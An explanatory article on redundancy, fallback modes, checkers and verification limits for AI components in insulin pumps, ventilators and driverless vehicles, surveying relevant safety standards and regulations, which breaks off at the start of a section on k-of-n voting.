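# Redundancy and Fallback in AI-Enabled Medical and Autonomous Systems

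## Redundancy, and why AI components are hard to verify

In engineering, redundancy means having more ways to perform or check a function than are needed when nothing fails. A fallback is the mode or channel that takes over when the main one fails or becomes suspect. Both ideas are much older than AI, but designers of medical devices and driverless vehicles now have a newer reason to rely on them. These systems contain components that learned their behaviour from data, and nobody knows how to prove in advance that such a component will behave correctly wherever it has to work. How much a second component helps depends on how the first one goes wrong and what the machine can still do afterwards.

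### A pump that can stop and a car that cannot

In some insulin pumps, a trained model reads glucose measurements and sets the dose. The software in such a pump, or in a driverless car at motorway speed, may detect that its model's output makes no sense. The pump can then stop dosing, which leaves time to respond because too little insulin harms a patient more slowly than too much. *Quantifying the impact of a short-interval interruption of insulin-pump infusion sets* (2008) describes patients interrupting delivery themselves when they disconnect the pump to shower, swim or exercise. A safe state is a condition that a system can hold without unacceptable risk, and a system is fail-safe if it can reach one after a failure by stopping or withholding its function.

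Stopping the pump is safe for perhaps an hour or two, though, and probably for less if the patient's glucose was already high. Pumps carry only rapid-acting insulin, which according to UW Medicine lasts four to five hours in most people, so a patient whose pump stops has no slow-acting reserve. Without insulin, the body burns fat and produces ketones, which can build up and cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition. NHS Scotland's *Insulin Pumps (continuous subcutaneous insulin infusion, CSII)* warns that this can happen within two to four hours of an interruption. Alberta Health Services' *Guidelines for the Safe Management of Insulin Pump Therapy in Hospital* (2021) call for staff to replace the missing background insulin within two hours, and Boston Children's Health Physicians' *TIDM Pump users- Sick day Guidelines* (2025) call for a ketone check once the interruption passes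 one hour.

The car does not have an hour to respond to a failure. Cutting power to the steering and brakes at speed could itself cause a crash, and even a controlled stop takes several seconds of steering, braking and watching the traffic. The car therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning it can keep performing the function after a failure, at full or reduced capability, at least until it has stopped somewhere acceptably safe. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard (ISO, 2022), calls that end point the minimal risk condition, the state that reduces the risk when a vehicle cannot complete its trip. At Level 3 of automation, on a scale from 0 to 5, a person must be ready to take over, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system must reach that condition alone. A Level 4 system also works only within its operational design domain, the stated conditions for which its makers designed it, and leaving that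 domain can trigger the fallback just as a broken sensor can.

Both machines use channels, voters and checkers. A channel is a complete path from input to output that can perform the function, or its safety-relevant part, by itself. In the car, a channel might consist of a camera, the network that finds objects in the picture, a planner and the link to the brakes. A voter compares the outputs of several channels and selects which one to act on. A checker tests the AI's output and can block or replace it. It is usually simpler than the AI. For example, a few lines of code can block any insulin dose above a fixed ceiling.

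A voter with two channels can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which channel is wrong, so two channels alone are most useful where a safe state exists. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. That approach would suit the pump, but the car needs a third channel, or another reason to trust one of the two, to keep driving.

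### Three ways a component goes wrong

A random fault is a physical hardware failure at an unpredictable time. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists cases from vehicle perception: a processor that overheats and fails, electromagnetic interference that flips a bit in the sensor data, and a lidar (a laser ranging sensor) whose connection drops out at certain temperatures. Such a fault seldom affects two separate units at once unless they share something, such as a power supply, so an identical copy is a very good remedy.

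A systematic fault is a flaw in specification, design, code or training that causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. A copy of the component has the same flaw. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* states that basic redundancy cannot prevent such failures, because both elements would behave in the same faulty way.

On its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems to measure its attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traced the loss of the rocket to code inherited from Ariane 4, which converted a number related to horizontal velocity without protection against values beyond its limit. The standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence.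 The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, according to a Universität Bielefeld page that reproduces the board's findings. The rocket then veered off its path and broke up.

Neither unit had a hardware fault. The specification required the processor to shut down on any exception, which is sensible if exceptions come from damaged hardware and a working backup can take over. Lions and colleagues attributed the requirement to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures.

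A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels from one cause. The paired temperature sensors can fail this way too. If both drift the same way, their readings still differ by less than 5 °C, and comparing them doesn't detect the fault.

Performance insufficiency is a wrong output from a component that is working as built. ISO 21448 gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway, though no part has broken and the code runs as written. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret such insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because ISO 26262, the older standard for electronic faults in vehicles, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with deviations from it. A detector that misreads a sign may not be deviating from any written specification.

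Researchers disagree about whether a trained component has a failure rate in the way a relay does. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system with a fault tree, a diagram that combines basic events into the probability of an accident, and includes the trained sign detector's insufficient performance as a separate event alongside random hardware failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects any use of hardware techniques on such models because software fails systematically and trained models are even harder to characterize. The rate seems real, but it depends on both the detector and its surroundings. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand in a dry city may miss many more when it snows, even though the detector itself has not changed.

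A redundant copy of a trained network makes the same mistake as the original on the same input. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tested whether small networks that read handwritten digits give repeatable results. They presented the same image 10,000 times and got the same result every time. They did not run two identical networks side by side because they expected the comparison to show only random hardware errors.

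A second copy with its own camera is slightly better, because its picture differs a little. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that one network had misread and rotated them step by step, and the network classified each image correctly at some angles. But they could identify the correct results only because they already knew the digit was 8. When two views of the same street produce "pedestrian" and "shadow", the disagreement is a reason for the car to slow down, but the car has no way to determine which view is right.

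### What verification would need

If copying a component does not remove a flaw, the obvious alternative is to find the flaw before the system goes into service. Verification means showing that a component meets its specification. With conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do, check the code against that description, and test the result. They can still miss flaws, as the Ariane engineers did. Each of these steps is difficult with a trained model, and "cannot be fully verified" refers to that difficulty, not to a lack of testing.

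AI components are hard to verify first because nobody can fully specify what they should do. A pedestrian detector, for example, should recognise someone on crutches, a child half hidden by a pram and a man lying in the road, but not a life-size figure on a poster. Nobody can turn this into a complete rule about pixel values. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises the same difficulty about specifying that an image contains a car. In practice, labelled examples serve as the specification, as *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) also observes. Such a specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect an example of every input, and it contains errors wherever an annotator has drawn a box badly or left one out. A model can also fit the examples by relying on irrelevant features.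 The National Academies report cites a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

AI components also lack a readable design to inspect. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that data determine a trained algorithm's behaviour, rather than instructions as in a classical one. The Ariane board could read the source code and establish that the programmers had protected only four of the seven variables at risk of this kind of error. Training produces millions or billions of numerical parameters, and an engineer who reads them will not find a line that makes the system miss wheelchairs. Research on explaining what networks do has made progress, but the National Academies still judge it impossible to find gaps and errors by inspecting a large model's internals.

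That leaves testing, but there are too many possible inputs to test. Even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the digit images, can take about 10^1888 forms if each pixel has 256 levels. Nearly all of those are meaningless noise, so the figure overstates the problem, but testers have to sample because no one can list the images that matter. Coverage is also hard to define for images, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Formal methods, which prove a property mathematically for a whole range of inputs, handle only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Direct testing cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates required for critical functions, because it would take more trials than any developer could run.

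Test results also hold only for conditions like those of the test. A medical imaging system trained on images from patients at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, even though its software is unchanged.

Writers on the subject often list non-determinism as another obstacle, as *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) does. Chance usually plays a part in training, and some hardware introduces small variations when a model runs, but Doran and Reif's finished networks always gave the same output for the same input. Such networks are still hard to verify because an engineer generally has to run them on a new input to find out what they will do.

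### Building the second channel differently

Because verification leaves flaws and copying duplicates them, designers turn to diversity. They build redundant channels differently to make them less likely to fail on the same input or from the same cause. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests using models with different architectures, or one architecture trained on different subsets of the data. Channels can also use different sources of information. Cheng and colleagues mention stereo cameras and lidar as alternative ways to reconstruct a scene, and a traffic light that transmits its state by radio so the car need not rely on seeing it. Systems without AI need diversity too. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) names a lack of diversity as a key factor in the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems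 failed in the same way as the primary ones.

Diversity among redundant networks gives only limited protection against shared errors. Two of Doran and Reif's networks, which differed only in numerical precision, misread 42 and 39 of 10,000 test images. Both gave the same wrong digit on 24 of those images, so a voter that checks only for agreement would have passed the errors. If the mistakes had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one image. Pairing the first network with a much weaker one of a different architecture, which made 151 errors, reduced the shared mistakes to 17. It also raised the number of disagreements from 30 to 152, and in a working system each disagreement may mean a needless stop.

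These were toy networks all trained on the same images, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a car. But the pattern is plausible well beyond digits. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* discusses similar disappointments with conventional software and attributes them to independent developers making similar mistakes, because parts of the problem are hard for everyone. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night is hard for any camera-based detector to spot, whoever trained it.

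A designer who adds a second channel can claim credit for it in the safety argument, a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. One such claim is that the two channels fail independently. This is false for two copies of one network whenever the network itself is at fault, and for two diverse networks somebody has to measure how independent their failures are. Lions and colleagues recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods demonstrate that it is correct. No accepted method can yet do that for a large trained model, so under this recommendation the designer has to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and base the safety argument on how the rest of the system responds when it is.

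## What standards and laws require when a part fails

Designers who assume that the model will sometimes be wrong must still satisfy rules written mostly for conventional electronics. Most of these rules require an outcome, such as freedom from unacceptable risk after any single failure, and let the designer decide how to achieve it. Few specifically require a second channel. Standards are not legally binding by themselves, but regulators and customers often expect manufacturers to follow them, and a manufacturer that uses another method usually has to show that it is as good.

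### Integrity levels in general industry

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable systems perform. It defines four safety integrity levels of increasing rigour, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 4 requires the rate of dangerous random hardware failures to be below 10^-8 per hour, or about one in 11,000 years, and each level below it allows a rate ten times higher. The level also determines how thoroughly engineers must specify, design and test the function to prevent systematic faults, for which the standard sets no failure rate.

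At SIL 4 the standard requires redundancy, because the hardware must still perform its function with at least one fault. At lower levels, whether it requires redundancy depends partly on how many of the possible failures are harmless or detected by self-tests. For systematic faults, two elements built to one level may together count as one level higher if the designer shows that they are independent, but adding a third element does not raise the level further.

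Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, note that IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults. They conclude that the development process for a trained component cannot directly meet functional-safety requirements, because the component's output can be wrong even when every step of the process was sound.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

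ISO 26262 defines its own automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers derive the level from how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver or someone else could still prevent it. In a driverless car, the last factor does little to lower the level because no driver can step in. Functions below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

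ISO 26262 does not generally require redundancy, but it gives designers a reason to use it. Under a procedure called ASIL decomposition, a designer may assign one safety requirement to two independent elements and develop one or both of them to a lower safety level. The original level is then written in brackets after the new one. Morikawa and Matsubara found no other method in the standards for lowering a level once the hazard analysis has set it.

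| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone. If a car must brake for anyone in its path, a camera channel and a lidar channel can share that requirement as B(D) + B(D) only if either one would stop the car without the other. A design in which the camera channel handles pedestrians and the lidar channel handles vehicles does not qualify, because neither channel covers everyone in the car's path.

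The designer must also prove independence by analysing dependent failures, which include common-cause failures and cascading failures, where one element's failure causes the other to fail. For every plausible cause, such as a shared power supply, clock or software library, the designer has to show that it cannot disable both elements or that some measure controls it. Under ISO 26262, duplicating hardware or software is generally not enough to lower the integrity level, because identical copies can fail from the same fault, as they did on Ariane 5. If the channels are trained models, the shared causes would also have to include the training data and the annotators who labelled it. Morikawa and Matsubara ask for diversity between redundant networks, for example through separate development teams.

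### Why the split divides rigour only

ISO 26262 does not credit two ASIL B channels with a joint failure rate as low as the product of their individual rates. People can assume it does because of how the levels add up: if QM counts as 0 and ASIL A through D count as 1 through 4, every permitted split sums to the original level. This resembles adding exponents, which multiplies probabilities.

The target for random hardware failures at ASIL D is fewer than 10^-8 per hour, and it still applies to the complete function after the function is split between channels. Suppose two channels each fail at 10^-7 per hour, the figure associated with ASIL B, and each runs for an hour between checks. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10^-14. If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that affects both channels, that chance rises to about 10^-9, which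 is 100,000 times as high. That would still meet the target, but the designer has to show this with a calculation that includes shared causes and cannot infer it from the two channels' ASIL ratings.

For software, ASIL B and ASIL D differ in the methods that the standard recommends, not in a failure probability that could be multiplied across channels. For example, at ASIL D the standard strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the result on its own, while its recommendation at ASIL B is weaker. Developers of two B(D) channels can do less of this work on each because two different teams seem unlikely to leave flaws that defeat both channels together, though nobody can calculate how unlikely. Integrating the channels and confirming that the result is safe must still meet ASIL D.

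That arrangement makes less sense for a trained network. The network runs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a single image may exercise nearly all of the code while testing almost nothing of what the network learned. Morikawa and Matsubara add that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. It is therefore unclear what evidence would qualify a network as ASIL B, and using two networks does not provide that evidence.

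The more usable split is D(D) + QM(D). As Morikawa and Matsubara describe it, developers build an independent monitor to the original level so that they can treat the trained component as having no safety role. But the monitor then has to meet the requirement alone. A simple checker can enforce a ceiling on insulin doses, but one that guarantees braking for every pedestrian has to find the pedestrians, which is the task the network was meant to do.

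Their other redundant design uses three or more networks. It relies on ISO 26262's rule for hardware faults, which treats a combination of three or more independent faults as safe and requires no further measures. They suggest that wrong outputs from three independent networks could be treated the same way. This seems too generous, because the networks' errors may well not be independent. Doran and Reif's digit readers shared far more errors than independent readers would.

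### Errors without a fault

Two detectors can pass the full ISO 26262 analysis and still both miss a pedestrian in fog. ISO 21448 covers such performance insufficiencies. It requires the absence of unreasonable risk, but has no integrity levels and no rule for splitting requirements. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger wrong behaviour. Where the risk is too high, they change the design, for example by adding a second kind of sensor or narrowing the operational design domain. They then gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations nobody has thought of.

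ISO/PAS 8800 extends both vehicle standards to AI. It covers the data, the training and the argument that the trained component is safe enough for its role. Redundancy is one of the measures a developer can choose. ISO issued the document as a publicly available specification, which is provisional and must later be converted into a more permanent document or withdrawn.

Outside vehicles, the nearest equivalent is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that contains guidance but no requirements. It sorts AI by usage level and technology class. The six usage levels (A1, A2, B1, B2, C and D) range from AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system to AI that is segregated so that it cannot affect the safety function. Existing techniques are enough to develop and review class I technology, only partly enough for class II, and do not work for class III. The report suggests three arrangements: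 a backup without AI, a supervisor that limits the AI to safe actions, and redundant models with a voter.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) gives an example of level D. Its models forecast how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship is refuelling, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches its flammability limit, regardless of the forecast. The forecast and the shutdown use the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could affect both. This does not weaken the safety claim for the shutdown, because nobody claims safety credit for the forecast. A driverless car's perception system cannot be placed at level D, because the car has no simple shutdown that would make perception optional.

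Flehmig and colleagues list the successor, TS 22440, as a committee draft, so designers who use AI in a safety function still have guidance but no finished general standard.

### Medical devices and the single-fault rule

IEC 61508 does not cover medical devices, though according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, its principles can guide their design. The central rule is in IEC 60601-1, the standard for electrical medical equipment, which requires a device to remain free of unacceptable risk in a single fault condition. In that condition, one means of reducing a risk is defective or one abnormal condition is present. European law, through the Medical Device Regulation, also requires protection in the event of a single fault.

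This requirement sets an outcome, which a single protective measure can achieve if its failure is extremely unlikely, as with reinforced insulation. Otherwise the designer generally needs a second measure and some way to find the first fault before the second measure fails too. A latent fault, one that stays unnoticed until the failed part is needed, can leave the device unprotected. If the dose checker in a pump stopped working in March and nobody noticed, it would not stop a wrong dose in June. The Johner Institute therefore advises designers to assume that a second fault will eventually occur if the first goes undetected.

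The Johner Institute advises designers to treat a fault as part of normal operation if it is likely, if they cannot detect it, or if they cannot estimate its probability. Wrong outputs from a trained model often meet at least one of these conditions. On a strict reading, a wrong output is then part of normal operation, and the checker's failure is the single fault. The device must therefore stay safe when the model is wrong and the checker has also failed, unless the device detects the checker's failure in time. This makes a model with one checker a weaker design than it may appear. The Johner Institute does not apply its advice to trained models in this way, but the inference is hard to avoid.

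A second channel can also make a device worse. The Johner Institute gives the example of an infusion pump with two sensors that check for air in the tube. If the pump stops whenever only one of them detects air, the patient's treatment is interrupted more often.

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. In an insulin pump, a motor that cannot physically deliver insulin faster than a certain rate is inherently safe design, a software dose ceiling is a protective measure, and a line in the manual is a warning. Redundancy is one of many protective measures, and the standard does not require it.

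IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, classifies software by the harm its failure could contribute to, with class C for death or serious injury. When assigning a class, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, but they may take account of protection outside it. A hardware limit on the dose, for example, can lower the class of the program that calculates it. Items within the software can have different classes if the manufacturer justifies this and segregates them, for instance by running them on processors that share no resources. As with an ASIL split, a well-separated checker lets developers apply less rigour to the model.

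ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of the specification ISO/TS 24971-2, gives manufacturers guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning but adds no requirements. It has an annex on devices with some autonomy but excludes large language models and other generative AI. The vote on the draft closed on 21 May 2026, and a later Johner Institute overview lists the specification as published. The overview recommends it as a checklist but calls its concepts inconsistent.

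### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 15(4) of the AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning redundancy, which it allows but does not require. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems "shall be as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A manufacturer that reaches the required resilience with a single channel therefore complies. The European standard on robustness, prEN 18229-5, is still a draft according to the Johner Institute's overview, so how much resilience is enough remains unsettled. In the meantime, the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section on redundancy and backup plans.

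The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The duties apply when the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by an outside body. The amended definition of a safety component includes parts meant to reduce risk, such as a checker, and parts whose failure endangers people. A purely therapeutic purpose therefore does not exempt an AI dose calculator.

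Two provisions could further reduce the effect on devices. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Adding a second channel might count as such a change, which would discourage manufacturers from adding one. The Commission may also limit how Article 15 applies where device law already protects people equally well, and it must specify such limits by 2 August 2027. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 proposal that would go further and make device law the primary framework.

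Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly. Only a few articles of the Act apply to vehicles and certain other products, mostly those on classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws. The European Union expects to add corresponding requirements to its vehicle legislation later. It already has separate type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

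On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the countries concerned have six months to object to the draft, numbered Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth object, it takes effect around the end of January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries under a different treaty.

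Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to show, through a safety argument and a safety management system, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* gives the benchmark as at least the level of a competent and careful human driver. The regulation calls the end point of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition", while ISO 21448 uses "minimal risk condition". These requirements don't specify a number of channels, but they will often make redundancy necessary in practice, because a vehicle that loses its only means of steering at speed could hardly meet the benchmark.

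In autumn 2026, delegates were still working out what the fallback requires. Documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rule-making, include a British list of open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition and what must happen after the car reaches one. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council proposed an explicit requirement to fall back to that condition when a person fails to take over in time. Another British paper identifies requirements for which the regulation contains no specific assessment.

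Japan has raised the issue of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, and wants the group to identify the problems before considering new rules. A checker has fewer intermediate results to test in such a system. In the United States, the federal road-safety agency is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

### Where each text stands in late 2026

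Committees have been revising several of the older standards, so a contract or safety argument should name the edition it relies on.

| Text | Position on redundancy | Edition or status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Demands it in hardware at SIL 4 | 2010 edition |
| ISO 26262 | Permits it and rewards independence | 2018 edition |
| ISO 21448 | Demands an outcome | 2022 edition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Permits it | Provisional specification, 2024 |
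| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Suggests it as one option | Guidance, 2024; successor TS 22440 in draft |
| IEC 60601-1 | Demands safety under a single fault | 2005 edition, amended 2012 and 2020 |
| ISO 14971 | Permits it as a protective measure | 2019 edition |
| IEC 62304 | Permits it and rewards separation | 2006 edition, amended 2015 |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Adds no requirement | Guidance, published 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Demands resilience and names redundancy as a means | Applies to high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2028; not directly to vehicles |
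| UN Regulation No. 185 | Demands an outcome | Not yet in force; due around the end of January 2027 |

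## Choosing a redundant arrangement from the features a system needs

Most of the standards leave the choice of arrangement to the designer. It is better to base that choice on what the machine must still do when something fails than on the arrangement's name. Three networks that fail on the same inputs may well protect people less than one network with a short checking program, even though three networks sound safer. A designer can make most of the choice by answering seven questions. Their order matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

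1. Is there a safe state, and how soon must the system reach it?
2. Must the function continue after a failure, and at what level?
3. Is a missing output worse than a wrong one?
4. Which kinds of failure must the design cover?
5. Can a simple component check the AI's output?
6. Is there an independent source of information?
7. Can a person step in quickly enough?

### Stopping or carrying on

A safe state is a condition of the patient or the vehicle, not the computer. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) take this point from Kopetz's work on real-time systems. A computer that shuts itself down after an error has only stopped producing output, which engineers call fail-silent behaviour. This is useful when the computer is one of several redundant channels, because the others can carry on without having to deal with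 bad data. But if a ventilator's only computer shuts down, the ventilator stops breathing for the patient.

The time available is the interval between the failure and the harm, and the system must detect the fault, switch over and reach the safe state within it. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 75 centimetres in the half second its software takes to confirm a fault, before it starts to brake.

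If the system can reach a safe state in time, a fail-safe design is usually enough and usually the cheapest. Otherwise some of the function has to continue, and the designer has to specify how much and for how long. The term "fail-operational" is too ambiguous to specify this. Stolte and colleagues found that some publications use it for a system that keeps its full function, while others use it for one that keeps a core function until it reaches a defined state. A supplier could deliver "fail-operational" steering that lasts thirty seconds after a fault to a customer who expected it to last the whole trip.

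Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that the redundancy a driverless car needs depends on what the car must still be able to do after a fault, not only on the fault. They model a Level 4 car and check whether its remaining parts would be good enough overall and in each direction around the vehicle. The directional check fails 292 times if the car must keep driving in a reduced form after a fault, and 73 times if it only has to stop. The parameters are invented, so the numbers describe no real car, but the direction of the effect is believable because a car that only has to stop in its lane needs less of a view to the side than one that must still change lanes. Their model also rates a capability by the weakest layer it depends on, so a spare lidar adds nothing if the car has only one computer and that computer has failed.

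### Missing outputs, wrong outputs and their causes

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists five words that engineers use to work through the ways an output can fail: omission, commission, early, late and value. For emergency braking, these would be not braking when someone is in the road, braking for no reason, braking too soon, braking too late and braking with the wrong force.

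A checker that can disconnect the AI protects against wrong outputs but makes missing outputs more common, because every output it rejects becomes a missing one. It therefore suits systems in which losing the function matters less. A backup that takes over when the main channel stops protects against missing outputs. In the basic form of this arrangement, the main channel has to detect its own failure and hand over. A computer crash is easy to detect, but it is harder to detect that a network is wrong when it reports an empty road with high confidence. Fenn and colleagues therefore consider combining the two arrangements, so that a checker decides when the backup takes over.

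Aviation guidance lets developers build the main channel to the strictest level, A, and an independent backup to level C. When the main channel is AI, as in this combination, Fenn and colleagues suggest the reverse, with the AI built to level C and the backup to level A. The safety argument then relies on the backup, and the AI provides better performance as long as it works.

The choice also depends on the causes of failure. Copies help only against random faults, and they need not be separate hardware. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal redundancy, in which one processor repeats the same computation at a different time. This requires less hardware and detects temporary disturbances such as a flipped bit, but a permanently damaged processor may produce the same wrong result both times. Systematic faults and performance insufficiencies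 call for a diverse channel or a checker that can recognise a wrong output.

### Checks, information and people

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, uses lane keeping in ordinary driver assistance as an example. A limit on steering force, which needs no cameras, stops the car from swerving violently out of its lane, and the driver can correct gentler errors that stay within the limit. At Level 3 and above, the system can no longer rely on the driver to do this, so it must also catch gentle errors that a force limit cannot detect, such as a slow drift towards the barrier.

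According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a checker relieves the AI of its safety requirements only if the checker can intervene in every type of AI failure. The paper's example is a model that estimates a battery's charge. If a checker caught impossible charge levels but not plausible wrong ones, developers would still have to show that the model was accurate.

Checkers also reject good outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied several kinds of monitor to a vision system for landing aircraft and concluded that the system was not available often enough for safety-critical use. The paper did not quantify the lost availability, so it is unclear how far the system fell short.

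A checker or second channel is more useful if it has its own source of information. Fenn and colleagues describe a separate sensor that looks only for conditions known to degrade the main network, such as poor light. They also cite a proposal that the checker should use the same inputs as the main system, because the main system's perception will always be better equipped. This objection is strong if both have to do the same task, but a light meter can detect darkness without being able to find a pedestrian. Sensors can also overlap in part. For example, radar can confirm that something is ahead of the car but cannot read a traffic light.

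A person counts as a fallback only if they notice the problem and can act on it in the time left. A nurse at the bedside may have minutes, but if there is only a second, the system has to handle the problem without human help.

### From the answers to an arrangement

A single channel is an option if its failure can do little harm. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* describes it as the weakest arrangement, because the loss or malfunction of any element compromises the whole channel. The table lists the alternatives. In a degraded mode, the system continues with less capability, for example at a lower speed. A hot standby is a spare channel that runs all the time, while a cold standby stays off until needed.

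| Arrangement | Choose it when | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels compared | The system can reach a safe state in time and can tolerate extra stops | Which channel is wrong; errors both channels share |
| Two-out-of-three voting | The function must continue, and both misses and false actions do harm | Errors that two channels share; failure of the voter |
| AI plus checker | A wrong output is worse than none, and a simple test can recognise it | Loss of the function; wrong outputs that pass the test |
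| Hot standby | The function must continue with almost no gap | Wrong outputs that nothing detects |
| Cold standby | The function can pause while the spare starts | The same, plus latent faults in the spare |
| Diverse versions | The design must cover flaws in software or training | Inputs that are hard for every version |
| Degraded mode | A reduced function is enough to keep people safe | How the system knows when to switch |
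| Values estimated from other sensors | The loss of one sensor matters, and others carry related information | Faults in the sensors behind the estimate; unfamiliar conditions |

Most real designs combine several rows, as three examples illustrate.

Stopping an intensive-care ventilator is not a safe state, because a patient who cannot breathe unaided comes to harm within minutes. If a trained model adjusts the pressure and rate of each breath, ventilation can continue without those adjustments. A conventional controller can take over in a degraded mode, using settings that a clinician chose earlier. Too much pressure injures the lungs, so the design also needs a checker with a pressure limit. The conventional controller must not fail, so it needs a hot standby and a separate power supply. In intensive care, a nurse with a hand-operated resuscitation bag is another fallback if the alarm works,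 but a patient who sleeps alone at home does not have this fallback.

A diagnostic alarm that warns staff when a patient is deteriorating is silent most of the time, so staff may not notice when it stops working. The designer can make it send a regular signal to a separate monitor, which alerts staff if the signal stops. Staff can then go back to checking patients by hand, which serves as the safe state. Missing a deteriorating patient is worse than a false alarm, so it makes sense to add a conventional alarm with fixed thresholds and let either alarm alert staff on its own. But the second alarm can also increase the number of false alarms, and staff who hear too many may stop responding.

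A delivery robot that moves at walking pace can usually stop within a metre, and a stationary robot on a pavement is mostly a nuisance. Two different obstacle detectors, either of which can stop the robot, would suit it well on a pavement. Stopping in the middle of a road is dangerous, so the designer can either give the robot a degraded mode that gets it to the kerb or exclude road crossings from its operational design domain. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) gives an example in which an automated car continues its last planned manoeuvre, then switches to a trajectory prepared for failures, and makes an emergency stop as a last resort. An emergency stop could leave a delivery robot in the road, so its last resort on a crossing would need more thought. A remote operator can free a stuck robot but is unlikely to prevent a collision that is one second away.

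### How voting changes misses and false actions

In this section, a k-of-n system acts when at least k of its n channels call for an action, such as sounding an alarm or braking. Suppose each channel independently fails to call for a needed action with probability m and calls for an unneeded one with probability f.

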